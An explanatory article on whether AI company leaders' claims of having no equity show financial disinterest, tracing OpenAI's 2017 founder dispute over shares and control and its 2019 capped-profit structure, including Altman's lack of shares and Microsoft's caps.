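# AI company leaders' claims to have no financial stake in their companies

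## What it means to have no financial stake in a company

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate subcommittee, "I have no equity in OpenAI." The quote is from the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). People cared because Altman had just asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable AI systems, and had offered to recommend people who could run it. Such advice is easier to trust from someone who has no financial stake in the outcome. The press soon linked his lack of equity to his motives, as Robison (2023) did in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*.

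Since OpenAI was founded in 2015, some leaders of AI companies who own no shares in the company they run have said so. Others own a large part of their company but say they don't do the work for money. Listeners often take either statement as a sign that the speaker isn't seeking power. Whether they should depends partly on what counts as a "stake", and people use the word much more loosely in ordinary speech than in company law.

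### How a leader can gain money

Equity, or shares, is part-ownership of a company. It gains value as the company does, and it may carry voting rights. A leader who owns shares in their own name has a direct stake. If the company is worth $100 billion, each 1% is worth $1 billion on paper. Salary differs from equity because it stays much the same whether the company's value doubles or halves.

An indirect stake is one that a person holds through a fund or another company. Suppose an investment fund owns 2% of a $100 billion company, and the company's leader put up a tenth of the fund's money. Before fees, the leader's stake is 0.2% of the company, or $200 million, but the leader does not appear on the company's list of shareholders. The leader could truthfully say "I own no shares" if that meant shares held directly, but the statement would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean the leader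 had no financial stake.

Someone who owns no shares today may still have a large financial stake in a company through options or a promised grant. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so its holder profits if the price goes up. A promised grant is a company's commitment to give someone shares in the future, usually on conditions such as staying for some years or reaching a target.

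US securities law partly addresses this through the concept of beneficial ownership. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of beneficial owner*, a person is the beneficial owner of a share if they have or share the power to vote or sell it, directly or indirectly, through any contract or arrangement. Options count if the person can exercise them within sixty days. The test therefore includes a leader who controls shares through a trust or their own company, but it doesn't include everyone who would profit. It excludes options that can't be exercised for another year. It also usually excludes passive investors in a fund, who receive part of the profit but have no say over when the fund votes or sells.

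A leader can also gain without holding the company's own shares, by owning part of a firm that does business with it, such as one that sells it chips or electricity or builds products on its software. A large contract with the company makes that firm, and the leader's stake in it, more valuable. Such a contract is a related-party deal, meaning a company's transaction with a person who helps run it or with a business in which that person has an interest.

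Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to disclose such deals. *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, a large shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a "direct or indirect material interest". An interest does not count as material if it comes only from owning shares in the other firm and everyone the rule covers owns less than 10% of that firm in total, even if the person also sits on its board. A chief executive could therefore own 8% of a $10 billion supplier, a stake worth $800 million, and this rule alone would not require their company to report its contract with the supplier. A similar exception covers people who own less than 10% of an investment partnership and have no part in running it.

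Financial disinterest, in the full sense, means having no money to gain or lose from a decision or from a company's success. Showing that a company's leader is disinterested would require ruling out every way they could gain or lose money, and a statement about equity usually addresses only one or two of these.

### Why money and votes can come apart

An ordinary share carries both economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of the money, for instance when the company pays a dividend or someone buys it. Voting rights give the holder a say in who runs the company. A company can allocate the two in different proportions.

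In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, the founder owns 10 shares with 10 votes each, and other people own the remaining 90 with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. If the company pays out $100 million, the founder receives only $10 million but can still outvote all the other shareholders combined. In general, if each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes and every other share carries one, the founder needs just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares for a majority. With 10 votes a share, that is a little more than 9%.

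A shareholder can have a much larger share of a company's votes than of its economic rights. When the rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, each of the public's shares carried one vote, while those of Elon Musk and a small group of insiders carried ten. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Musk has about 42% of the economic rights and more than 80% of the votes. It also reports that unequal votes have become much more common among US companies selling shares to the public for the first time. About 35% of those companies had them in 2025, compared with roughly 10% in 2000, and most of the recent growth came from technology companies led by founders and backed by venture capital funds.

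Special classes of shares are the best-known way to separate control of a company from economic ownership, but there are others. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that any arrangement raises the same concerns if it gives someone more control than their economic ownership would suggest. Some people with control have no economic rights at all. For example, the directors of a nonprofit that controls a business may decide who runs it but have no claim on its profits. Economic rights can also be capped. Under OpenAI's capped profit arrangement of 2019, investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple of their investment, and the rest went to the nonprofit. A public benefit corporation, by contrast, is a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns, and its shares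 can combine economic and voting rights however its founders choose.

Holding a majority of votes may not keep a leader in office longer. Adams and Ferreira looked at US companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 and found no sign that chief executives lasted longer where voting rights were unequal. Their comparison is descriptive, so it cannot show whether extra votes help a particular leader stay in office. Still, some leaders want votes for reasons other than money. When Musk asked for more control at Tesla, where every share has one vote, he said he was worried about "building a robot army here and then being ousted".

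### Leading a company without owning it

A person can also run a company without owning any shares in it. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum* puts the board in charge of a company's business and doesn't require directors to own stock unless the company's own rules do. The bylaws or the board determine how the chief executive and other officers are chosen, and state law doesn't require them to own stock either.

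A chief executive holds most of the daily power in a company, and usually hires the senior staff, proposes the budget, negotiates with investors and decides much of what the board hears. A board seat adds a vote on major decisions, including who should be chief executive. A leader without shares can have these powers but lacks protection against removal. Ordinarily, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without a reason, and directors can remove a chief executive.

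Influence over who else sits on the board is very valuable, because chief executives who suggest candidates help choose the people who can dismiss them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board often chooses new directors itself. A leader on the board can therefore influence its membership for years without owning anything.

A board has to consider staff loyalty even though it has no legal force. If the engineers would follow a dismissed leader to a competitor, the board still has the right to dismiss the leader, but doing so might harm the company too much. This matters most in companies whose value is largely in what their employees know.

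Running an AI company also brings access to governments. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman, an IBM executive and a retired professor which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". None of them needed to own shares in an AI company to testify, and a law that follows such advice binds competitors as well as the adviser's own firm.

### Conflicts of interest on a board

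When a leader has money at stake in a decision, the usual remedy is to let other people decide. Under the Delaware Code, a director is disinterested if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it, and have no material relationship with someone who does. An interest is material if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's judgement. Benefits that go to the company or to all its shareholders alike do not count.

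Being disinterested in the legal sense is a narrower idea than having no financial stake in the company. A director who owns a billion dollars of shares can be disinterested when the board votes on a new data center, because every shareholder gains in proportion. But a director can fail the test without owning any shares if the company is about to buy a business from their brother or their employer. The test applies to each deal separately, so the same person may be disinterested for one deal but not for another. Owing a board seat to someone with an interest in the deal is not, by itself, evidence against a director. A board that a chief executive helped to select may therefore be legally disinterested, whether or not people would ordinarily call it independent.

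Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a personal interest in it. Delaware's rules on conflicts encourage this more than they require it. A court will not undo a deal just because the conflicted director attended the meeting, or even voted, if the board knew the material facts and a majority of its disinterested members approved the deal in good faith. The deal is also protected if disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed vote, or if it is shown to be fair. Recusals can therefore differ in extent. Someone may abstain from the final vote after months of negotiating the terms, or may stay out of the matter from the start. In both cases they keep the investment and still profit if their colleagues approve the deal.

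### Three claims that sound alike

"I am paid little", "I do not gain if the company succeeds" and "I do not want power" are different claims, though people often treat them as the same. Each could be true while the other two are false.

A chief executive's salary is a poor guide to what they stand to gain from the company, most clearly when that salary is one dollar. *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2011) found that these executives made up the lost salary through less visible pay in shares and options, and ended with about as much as other chief executives. *One dollar CEOs* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2020) reported that one-dollar executives received more total pay on average than their peers, while their companies' shares did worse. *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries*, which covers 93 chief executives between 1993 and 2011, gives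 a kinder account of the motive. It treats the dollar salary as a gesture of sacrifice in companies in crisis and as a signal of better results to come in growing ones.

Claims about pay and claims about gain can both be checked in documents, but checking gain requires far more documents. The employment contract and the record of bonuses and share awards are enough to check pay. Checking gain would require the list of shareholders, the option agreements, any promise of future shares, the ownership of the funds that invested, and the leader's holdings in suppliers and customers. Public companies have to publish part of this, including a table of what directors and officers own. The rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires them to show voting power and investment power separately. Private companies can keep nearly all of this information confidential.

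Before a private company can sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under SEC guidance, a company filing an S-1 for its first public sale must disclose its related-party deals, and the federal rule covers deals going back over the last three full financial years. The 10% exceptions still apply, so even an S-1 may omit some outside investments.

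On 13 November the SEC (2026) proposed loosening its rules on pay disclosure. Companies would report in detail on the pay of two executives in most cases, instead of the usual five or more, and the threshold for reporting perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000. They would still have to disclose a chief executive's salary and share awards. The proposal is not final and the existing rules remain in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

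Share registers, bylaws and contracts show how much control a person has, but they can't establish whether the person wants it, since someone can hold control reluctantly or want it and fail to get it. That has to be inferred from what the person asked for in negotiations, what they gave up when they could have kept it, whether they left other people able to remove them, and how they behaved when those people tried. This evidence can be read in more than one way. For example, a leader who turns down shares may care little for control, or may already have enough of it through their position.

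## 2015 to 2018: OpenAI's founders argue over shares and control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders tried and failed to agree on who would own a new company and who would run it. Many of their emails, texts and private notes from that year, which show much of what they asked for, are now public because one founder, Elon Musk, sued two of the others. Musk, who runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, had been OpenAI's largest donor. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. The jury in the 2026 trial found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of 2017 is right.

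### A charity with no private gain

In June 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk a plan for an AI lab. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes the email. Under the plan, a foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it when the proper use wasn't obvious. Researchers would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator, so that any fortune they made would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Altman expected this to remove some of the conflict of interest. He also suggested that the team's leader probably shouldn't sit on the governing board.

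Musk agreed to all of it, but by November he was less sure about the structure. In one email that month he proposed an independent charity that would keep any surplus in reserve. In another he complained that Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought an ordinary for-profit corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

The founders chose to set up OpenAI as a charity. Its articles of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015, include a promise that it "is not organized for the private gain of any person". In the launch post three days later, the founders wrote that not needing to earn a return left them free to pursue whatever would most benefit humanity. Musk testified in 2026 that he had also wanted to keep companies like Google from being the only ones to control AI. Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying that he could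 have started OpenAI as a for-profit and "chose not to".

These promises were about money. Nobody could own shares in OpenAI, but it still needed leaders, and Altman and Musk became its co-chairs.

Musk's donations gave him no shares, but they added to his influence because OpenAI relied on him for most of its cash. He testified that he gave $38 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had pledged $1 billion. The $38 million appears to include rent on OpenAI's offices, which he paid until 2020, although Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) dates the whole sum to between December 2015 and May 2017. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million, and that he also gave early employees equity interests of his own worth a multiple of that. Brockman admitted under oath that he never gave the $100,000 he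 had mentioned in a fundraising email, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026).

### Why the founders wanted a company

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later chief scientist, wrote that spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially. He estimated that the hardware for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, would eventually cost up to $10 billion. On 13 July Brockman reported after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that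 night that it was time for "the next step".

Later that month Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent him Brockman and Sutskever's terms. Brockman was fairly set on an equal split of the shares. The two men would accept Musk having more control if he gave the company more of his time, but not if he gave it less. They also wanted an "ironclad" agreement, which Zilis called non-negotiable, that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. After an initial two or three years, several people would have to share power over the company. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company. In late August he told his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, to keep withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

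### The draft split of shares and board seats

Brockman and Sutskever soon gave way on the equal split. On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60%. That month Birchall sent Musk a tidied version of an ownership table that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. The tidied table, now Exhibit 153, allotted Musk 51.20%.

The founders discussed the board separately. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for Altman, Brockman and himself, which would have let the three of them block Musk if they stuck together. In an email of 13 September Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors. Together the two documents give this picture of the proposed company:

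| | Shares in the draft ownership table | Initial board seats Musk asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 51.20% | 4 |
| Sam Altman | 11.01% | 1 |
| Greg Brockman | 11.01% | 1 |
| Ilya Sutskever | 11.01% | 1 |
| Everyone else, including employees | 15.77% | 0 |

Altman was therefore in line for shares in 2017. Sutskever and Brockman drew up the table, so it doesn't prove that Altman had asked for shares. But in another email that month, copied to Altman, Brockman noted that he and Altman could each invest much more than Sutskever. The plan thus seems to have been for Altman to invest money as well as receive a founder's share.

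Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". His four seats would fall from 57% of the votes to 33% on a board of 12, or to 25% on a board of 16, which he called his minimum comfort level.

However, Musk also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could block an addition. If Musk's four appointees voted as he wished, the board couldn't add enough directors to end his majority without his consent. He may well have meant to let the board grow, but the email set no deadline for it to do so.

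According to OpenAI's 2024 post, Musk also told the others on a call that he didn't care about equity personally and only needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. This is his opponents' account, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, he was saying this while asking for more than half the shares and most of the board. On 15 September Birchall, on Musk's instructions, registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new company.

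### The email of 20 September

Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment when they realized they had made a mistake. They were "happy to give up on the equity, personal control, make ourselves easily firable" to work with Musk, but they would not accept a structure that could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

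Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever and Brockman answered that his conduct in the negotiation had shown otherwise. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control as the company neared AGI, even if he didn't intend to at the time. They also disagreed with his argument that their freedom to leave was their greatest power, because the company would matter more than any individual in it once it neared AGI.

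They had different doubts about Altman. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. They said they couldn't fully trust his judgment because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve.

The same email credits Altman with giving deep and correct answers when the two were stuck, and with standing his ground against Musk when they had not, so they were not simply hostile to him. Their questions show that they could not tell what he wanted, even after working closely with him for almost two years, and that the title puzzled them rather than the shares. The questions don't establish that he wanted power.

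Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and so had not pressed the question of control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They now saw shares and control as separate matters.

Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever made a firm commitment to stay, and added, "Discussions are over." Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" but didn't answer their questions. According to Zilis's notes, Altman told her that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages "childish at times", and planned to take ten days away to think about how much he wanted to work with them.

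Altman was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but according to Brockman's notes of 6 November, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he told Brockman and Sutskever that if they weren't going to be happy with it, they should work out the public benefit corporation instead. He said his own views on the matter were weakly held.

### Brockman's private journal

Brockman has kept a journal on his laptop since 2010. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman told the court he wrote it for himself. That makes it better evidence of motive than a public statement, though people try out thoughts in a journal that they never act on.

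In September 2017 Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reports that the judge quoted this entry when she sent the case to trial. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* quotes a longer version, in which Brockman also asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would choose. Under oath, Brockman called the money a secondary motive but said "it definitely mattered". His stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

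Musk's lawyers relied most on Brockman's notes of 6 November, in which he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He didn't want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". ("B-corp" was the founders' name for a public benefit corporation.) He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Yet Zilis had told Musk in September that Brockman would like to keep the nonprofit structure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

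OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why he and Sutskever should refuse Musk's terms, that they did refuse them, and that nobody lied to him. It also published Brockman's ranking of the options from the same entry: first a public benefit corporation with an "appropriate control structure", then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something of their own. The entry looks less like a plot in context, but there is still evidence that Brockman wanted a for-profit company and wanted Musk gone.

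### Altman's and Musk's accounts in court

On 12 May 2026 Altman testified that Musk's insistence on complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable". Musk said he wanted control only in the early days, but he would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

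Musk's email confirms that he wanted initial control, and his annoyed reply to Zilis in August fits the claim that he resisted a binding limit. The evidence for the remark about his children is weaker because it comes from what the defendants, Altman and OpenAI, recalled more than eight years later.

Musk testified that he wanted a majority because he was providing most of the capital and needed to make sure the company went in the right direction. He said his share would have shrunk as investors joined, as it had at Tesla, where he once had a majority and now owned about 15%. OpenAI says he gave no assurance that he would give up his majority on the board. The Tesla comparison doesn't show whether he would have given up control of OpenAI, because he was still Tesla's chief executive when he testified.

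He also said that Altman had at first supported the plan and then turned Brockman and Sutskever against it. In his view, the two had gone back on an agreement because they wanted "as much shareholder ownership as possible". The documents partly support his account. Sutskever and Brockman had themselves proposed a share table that gave Musk a majority, and they objected only when they were about to commit. Brockman's journal also shows that he cared about his own wealth. But he and Sutskever had already accepted 11.01% each instead of an equal split, and on 20 September they offered to give up all their equity.

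The quarrel was partly about money. Altman testified that he was frustrated by how little of the company Musk's proposals left for the others, and that he had wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. But they had been ready to compromise on shares, and broke with Musk over whether anyone could later take control from him.

### Musk leaves OpenAI

The argument over control continued after the plan for a company collapsed. By OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more seats on its board, promising not to quit for a time, and agreeing not to recruit its staff if they left. The extra seats would have given him more votes but no ownership. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed.

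Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, traces Altman's later appointment as chief executive to this struggle. In August 2018, less than a year after his co-founders had set aside 11.01% of a company for him, Altman wrote to Musk that he was inclined to take no equity.

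## 2019: OpenAI caps investors' profits and Altman takes no shares

On 19 September 2018, a few weeks after Altman's email to Musk, OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership called OpenAI LP. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that its leaders had wanted a structure that could attract the $10 billion they thought AGI would take. Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), which was 0.5% of that amount. Microsoft and other backers could supply billions, but Fortune (2025) reports that they wanted a return and would not donate the money.

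OpenAI decided to let investors make money up to a limit. Brockman and Sutskever announced the decision on 11 March 2019 and called the new structure a "capped-profit" company.

### How the cap worked

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners put in money or work in return for a share of the profits. At OpenAI, the limited partners were the investors and employees. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and OpenAI told the US tax authorities that this was how the nonprofit kept control of the partnership.

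Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI printed this warning in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork.

Any profits the partnership paid out went first to investors and employees, until each had received the maximum OpenAI had negotiated in their agreement. Everything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell.

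An investor keeps what their stake earns up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit receives the rest. For example, someone who invested $10 million at a cap of 100 times could receive at most $1 billion. If their stake would otherwise have earned $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it would have earned $900 million, they would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake.

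The nonprofit would therefore be paid last, and its claim would be worth a great deal only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Brockman and Sutskever expected that it would, writing that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than OpenAI would owe its investors and staff.

### Which directors could hold stakes and vote

The nonprofit had eight directors in March 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other five, including Zilis and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, did not.

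OpenAI allowed only a minority of its directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on payouts to investors and employees, or on other decisions where those groups' interests might conflict with the mission. The voting rule was stricter than Delaware's ordinary conflict-of-interest law, under which a deal can be valid even if the conflicted director votes.

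On a board of eight, a minority is at most three. Brockman and Sutskever both came to own stakes worth billions of dollars. If they already had stakes in 2019, Altman could have been the third, but only if none of the outside directors had one. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors, and OpenAI did not explain whether it counted the foundation's investment as his. If it did count the investment as his, giving Altman shares would have broken the rule, because four of the eight directors would have had stakes.

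This was a real reason for Altman to hold no shares, but he didn't have to refuse them. OpenAI could have appointed a ninth director from outside, for example, which would have made four stakeholders a minority.

The voting rule mattered more for Altman's own position. If Brockman and Sutskever were the only directors with stakes, six directors could vote on payments to investors, and Altman was one of them. If he had taken shares, only the five outside directors could have voted. The rule therefore gave a chief executive without shares more formal power than one with them, though that doesn't establish that Altman gave up shares to keep his vote.

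The rules also defined independent directors narrowly. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition by Helen Toner, who joined the board later. She testified that an independent director was one with no financial interest in OpenAI, and that Altman's seat was supposed to be an independent one. By that definition, a chief executive could count as independent even though the company employed him and relied on him to raise money.

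### Altman's reasons

In 2023, some years after the decision, Altman publicly gave two main reasons for taking no shares. One, as Robison reports, was that he wanted most of the board to be independent of the company. The other was that he already had enough money. That June, he said that other people found the idea of "having enough money" hard to grasp.

Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) gives a broadly similar account. People familiar with the matter said that Altman was already very wealthy from investing in start-ups. He told people that the project was not designed to make money, and he thought that owning none of it would help him stay aligned with its original mission. They also said that his decision put off some potential investors, who worried that he saw no upside in OpenAI. If so, taking no shares made it harder for him to raise money,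 which is some evidence that he wasn't doing it to impress investors, though it could still have impressed employees or governments.

The two reasons are compatible, but they support different conclusions about him. If he had enough money, refusing more was a small sacrifice and doesn't tell us much about what else he wanted. The concern for the board's independence looks more principled, but refusing shares also let him keep his vote, and we can't separate the two motives.

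Altman described another benefit of having no equity at an event in Abu Dhabi in June 2023. "I like being non-conflicted," he said, and he put the chance that OpenAI would someday have to make "a very strange decision" at well above zero. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Is Staying Private So It Can Make ‘Strange’ Decisions* (2023), he also didn't want to sell shares to the public, because he wanted to keep full control over the technology as it became more powerful. Both answers were about freedom to act. A leader with no shares can make a decision that ruins the share price without losing money. That may be good for safety, but it also removes one restraint on the leader. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reported in October 2026 that he later regretted not taking shares.

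Musk also disclaimed a stake in 2019. OpenAI says it offered him equity in the new partnership and that he declined. On the day of the announcement, he asked Altman to tell people that he had "no financial interest" in it. Eighteen months earlier, he had been negotiating for more than half the shares in a similar company. He had since failed to get control and left the board, so his request looks more like an attempt to distance himself from the project than a sign that he had never wanted to run it.

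### Whether the cap showed restraint

OpenAI's leaders made commitments that people who cared only about getting rich would have had little reason to make. Start-up founders normally offer investors unlimited returns to make up for the risk of losing everything, but OpenAI's leaders asked investors to accept a cap. They also accepted a limit on what employees, including themselves, could earn. And they repeated the Charter's commitment that OpenAI would merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize.

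Even Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was fairly mild about the early caps. He told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had capped the terms so that investors "couldn't make infinite profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He objected much more strongly to the later deal with Microsoft.

Others doubted the arrangement from the start. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) mocked OpenAI for switching sectors "willy-nilly" while insisting that its intentions were pure. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that when Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, saw the term sheet, he messaged Zilis that it was a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He wasn't sure it fitted the story of a noble cause that was not about money. A year after the announcement, Irpan (2020) asked how anyone could know that the cap wouldn't rise from 100 times to 1,000 times, or that directors with stakes wouldn't use their wealth to take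 over the board.

These doubts can be partly tested. A cap that OpenAI could never reach, or could raise whenever it became inconvenient, would show much less restraint than one likely to cost investors money.

### How large OpenAI had to become

If an investor's share of a company stays the same, the stake is worth 100 times its price once the company's value has grown 100-fold. Suppose OpenAI was worth $3 billion when the first investors came in. If their stakes worked like ordinary shares, the cap would start to limit their returns once the company was worth $300 billion, or $600 billion if later investors had halved their share of the company.

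In 2019 the cap seemed purely symbolic, because either number looked absurd for a research lab with about 100 employees and no products. In June 2023 OpenAI was worth $27 billion, less than a tenth of $300 billion. But when Musk's lawyers questioned Altman under oath in 2025, he accepted that buyers and sellers had recently valued it at $500 billion. On these assumptions, the cap could have begun to matter around 2025.

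The 100-times figure applied only to the first round, however, and most of the money came from Microsoft, on different terms. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, the caps on Microsoft's three investments were as follows:

| Year | Microsoft's investment | Cap | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
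| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times at first | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | about 7 times overall | $92 billion |

The filing comes from OpenAI's opponents, but other evidence supports these figures. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent Microsoft's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion, exactly the sum of the three caps, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. Altman had also said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. So OpenAI lowered the multiple in later rounds, as it had said it would.

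Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wasn't impressed by the cap. In July 2019 she wrote to colleagues that it was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. She added that it was "Sam's call on his cap". Musk's lawyers say OpenAI agreed at Microsoft's request to leave the 20-times figure out of the public announcement. People who read about the cap therefore couldn't judge how much it limited the largest investor.

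OpenAI's later growth weakens Hood's point, though she was right about 2019. When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company. At a $500 billion valuation, that stake was worth $135 billion, well above the original cap of $92 billion. The comparison is rough because a stake's value on paper differs from money the partnership has paid out. Still, it suggests the cap was no longer a formality by the time OpenAI removed it.

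The cap also applied only to returns on investment, not to what an investor earned by selling services to OpenAI. Hood observed that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling OpenAI computing through its Azure cloud service than from any capped return.

Altman still had to make money for investors, despite the cap and his lack of shares. In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's second investment, he told its executives that he would prefer "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, so he had a strong reason to please them whether or not he would share in the profit.

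### Who could change the cap

OpenAI had kept open the option of changing the arrangement. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman and Sutskever promised to remain committed to the mission but didn't promise to keep the cap. They hoped the arrangement would work until the mission was complete, but wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, but it soon needed Microsoft's agreement for large changes. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists the decisions that investors had to approve, including changes to the company's structure and to how it distributed money. Investors voted in proportion to what they had contributed, and Microsoft had an effective veto because it had contributed 85% of the total.

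Microsoft's veto protected investors against a lower cap, but Microsoft had no reason to block a higher one, which would bring it more money. A higher cap would leave less for the nonprofit, so it was up to the nonprofit's directors to resist one. Under the 2019 rules, only directors without stakes could vote on such a question, and Altman counted as one of them.

OpenAI agreed to let the cap rise. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that it would go up by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce or publicly discuss the change at the time. Evidence at the trial supports the reports. Smith's memo to Microsoft's board had a footnote about a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, and Musk's lawyers described the same increase in the 2023 agreement.

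A cap that rises 20% a year roughly doubles in four years. If the increase also applied to the first investors, their limit would pass 1,000 times their investment after 13 increases, so Irpan's worry about a slide from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable. Worse for the nonprofit, the surplus might never arrive, because investors would never reach the cap if the total paid to them grew by less than 20% a year.

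OpenAI did have a reasonable argument for some increase in the cap. A fixed multiple becomes less attractive the longer an investor has to wait for it. Getting back six times your money after ten years is a return of about 20% a year, but after twenty years it is only about 9%. Investors who expected a long wait would want compensation for it, and without it they might press OpenAI to make profits sooner. That could justify a rising cap, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left the public with the impression that the cap was fixed.

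### Money above the cap, and control over it

The cap applied to investors and employees with stakes in OpenAI, so it took no money from Altman, who had no stake. It also did not limit anyone's control of OpenAI. Altman remained its chief executive and a director of the nonprofit that would receive any profits above the cap.

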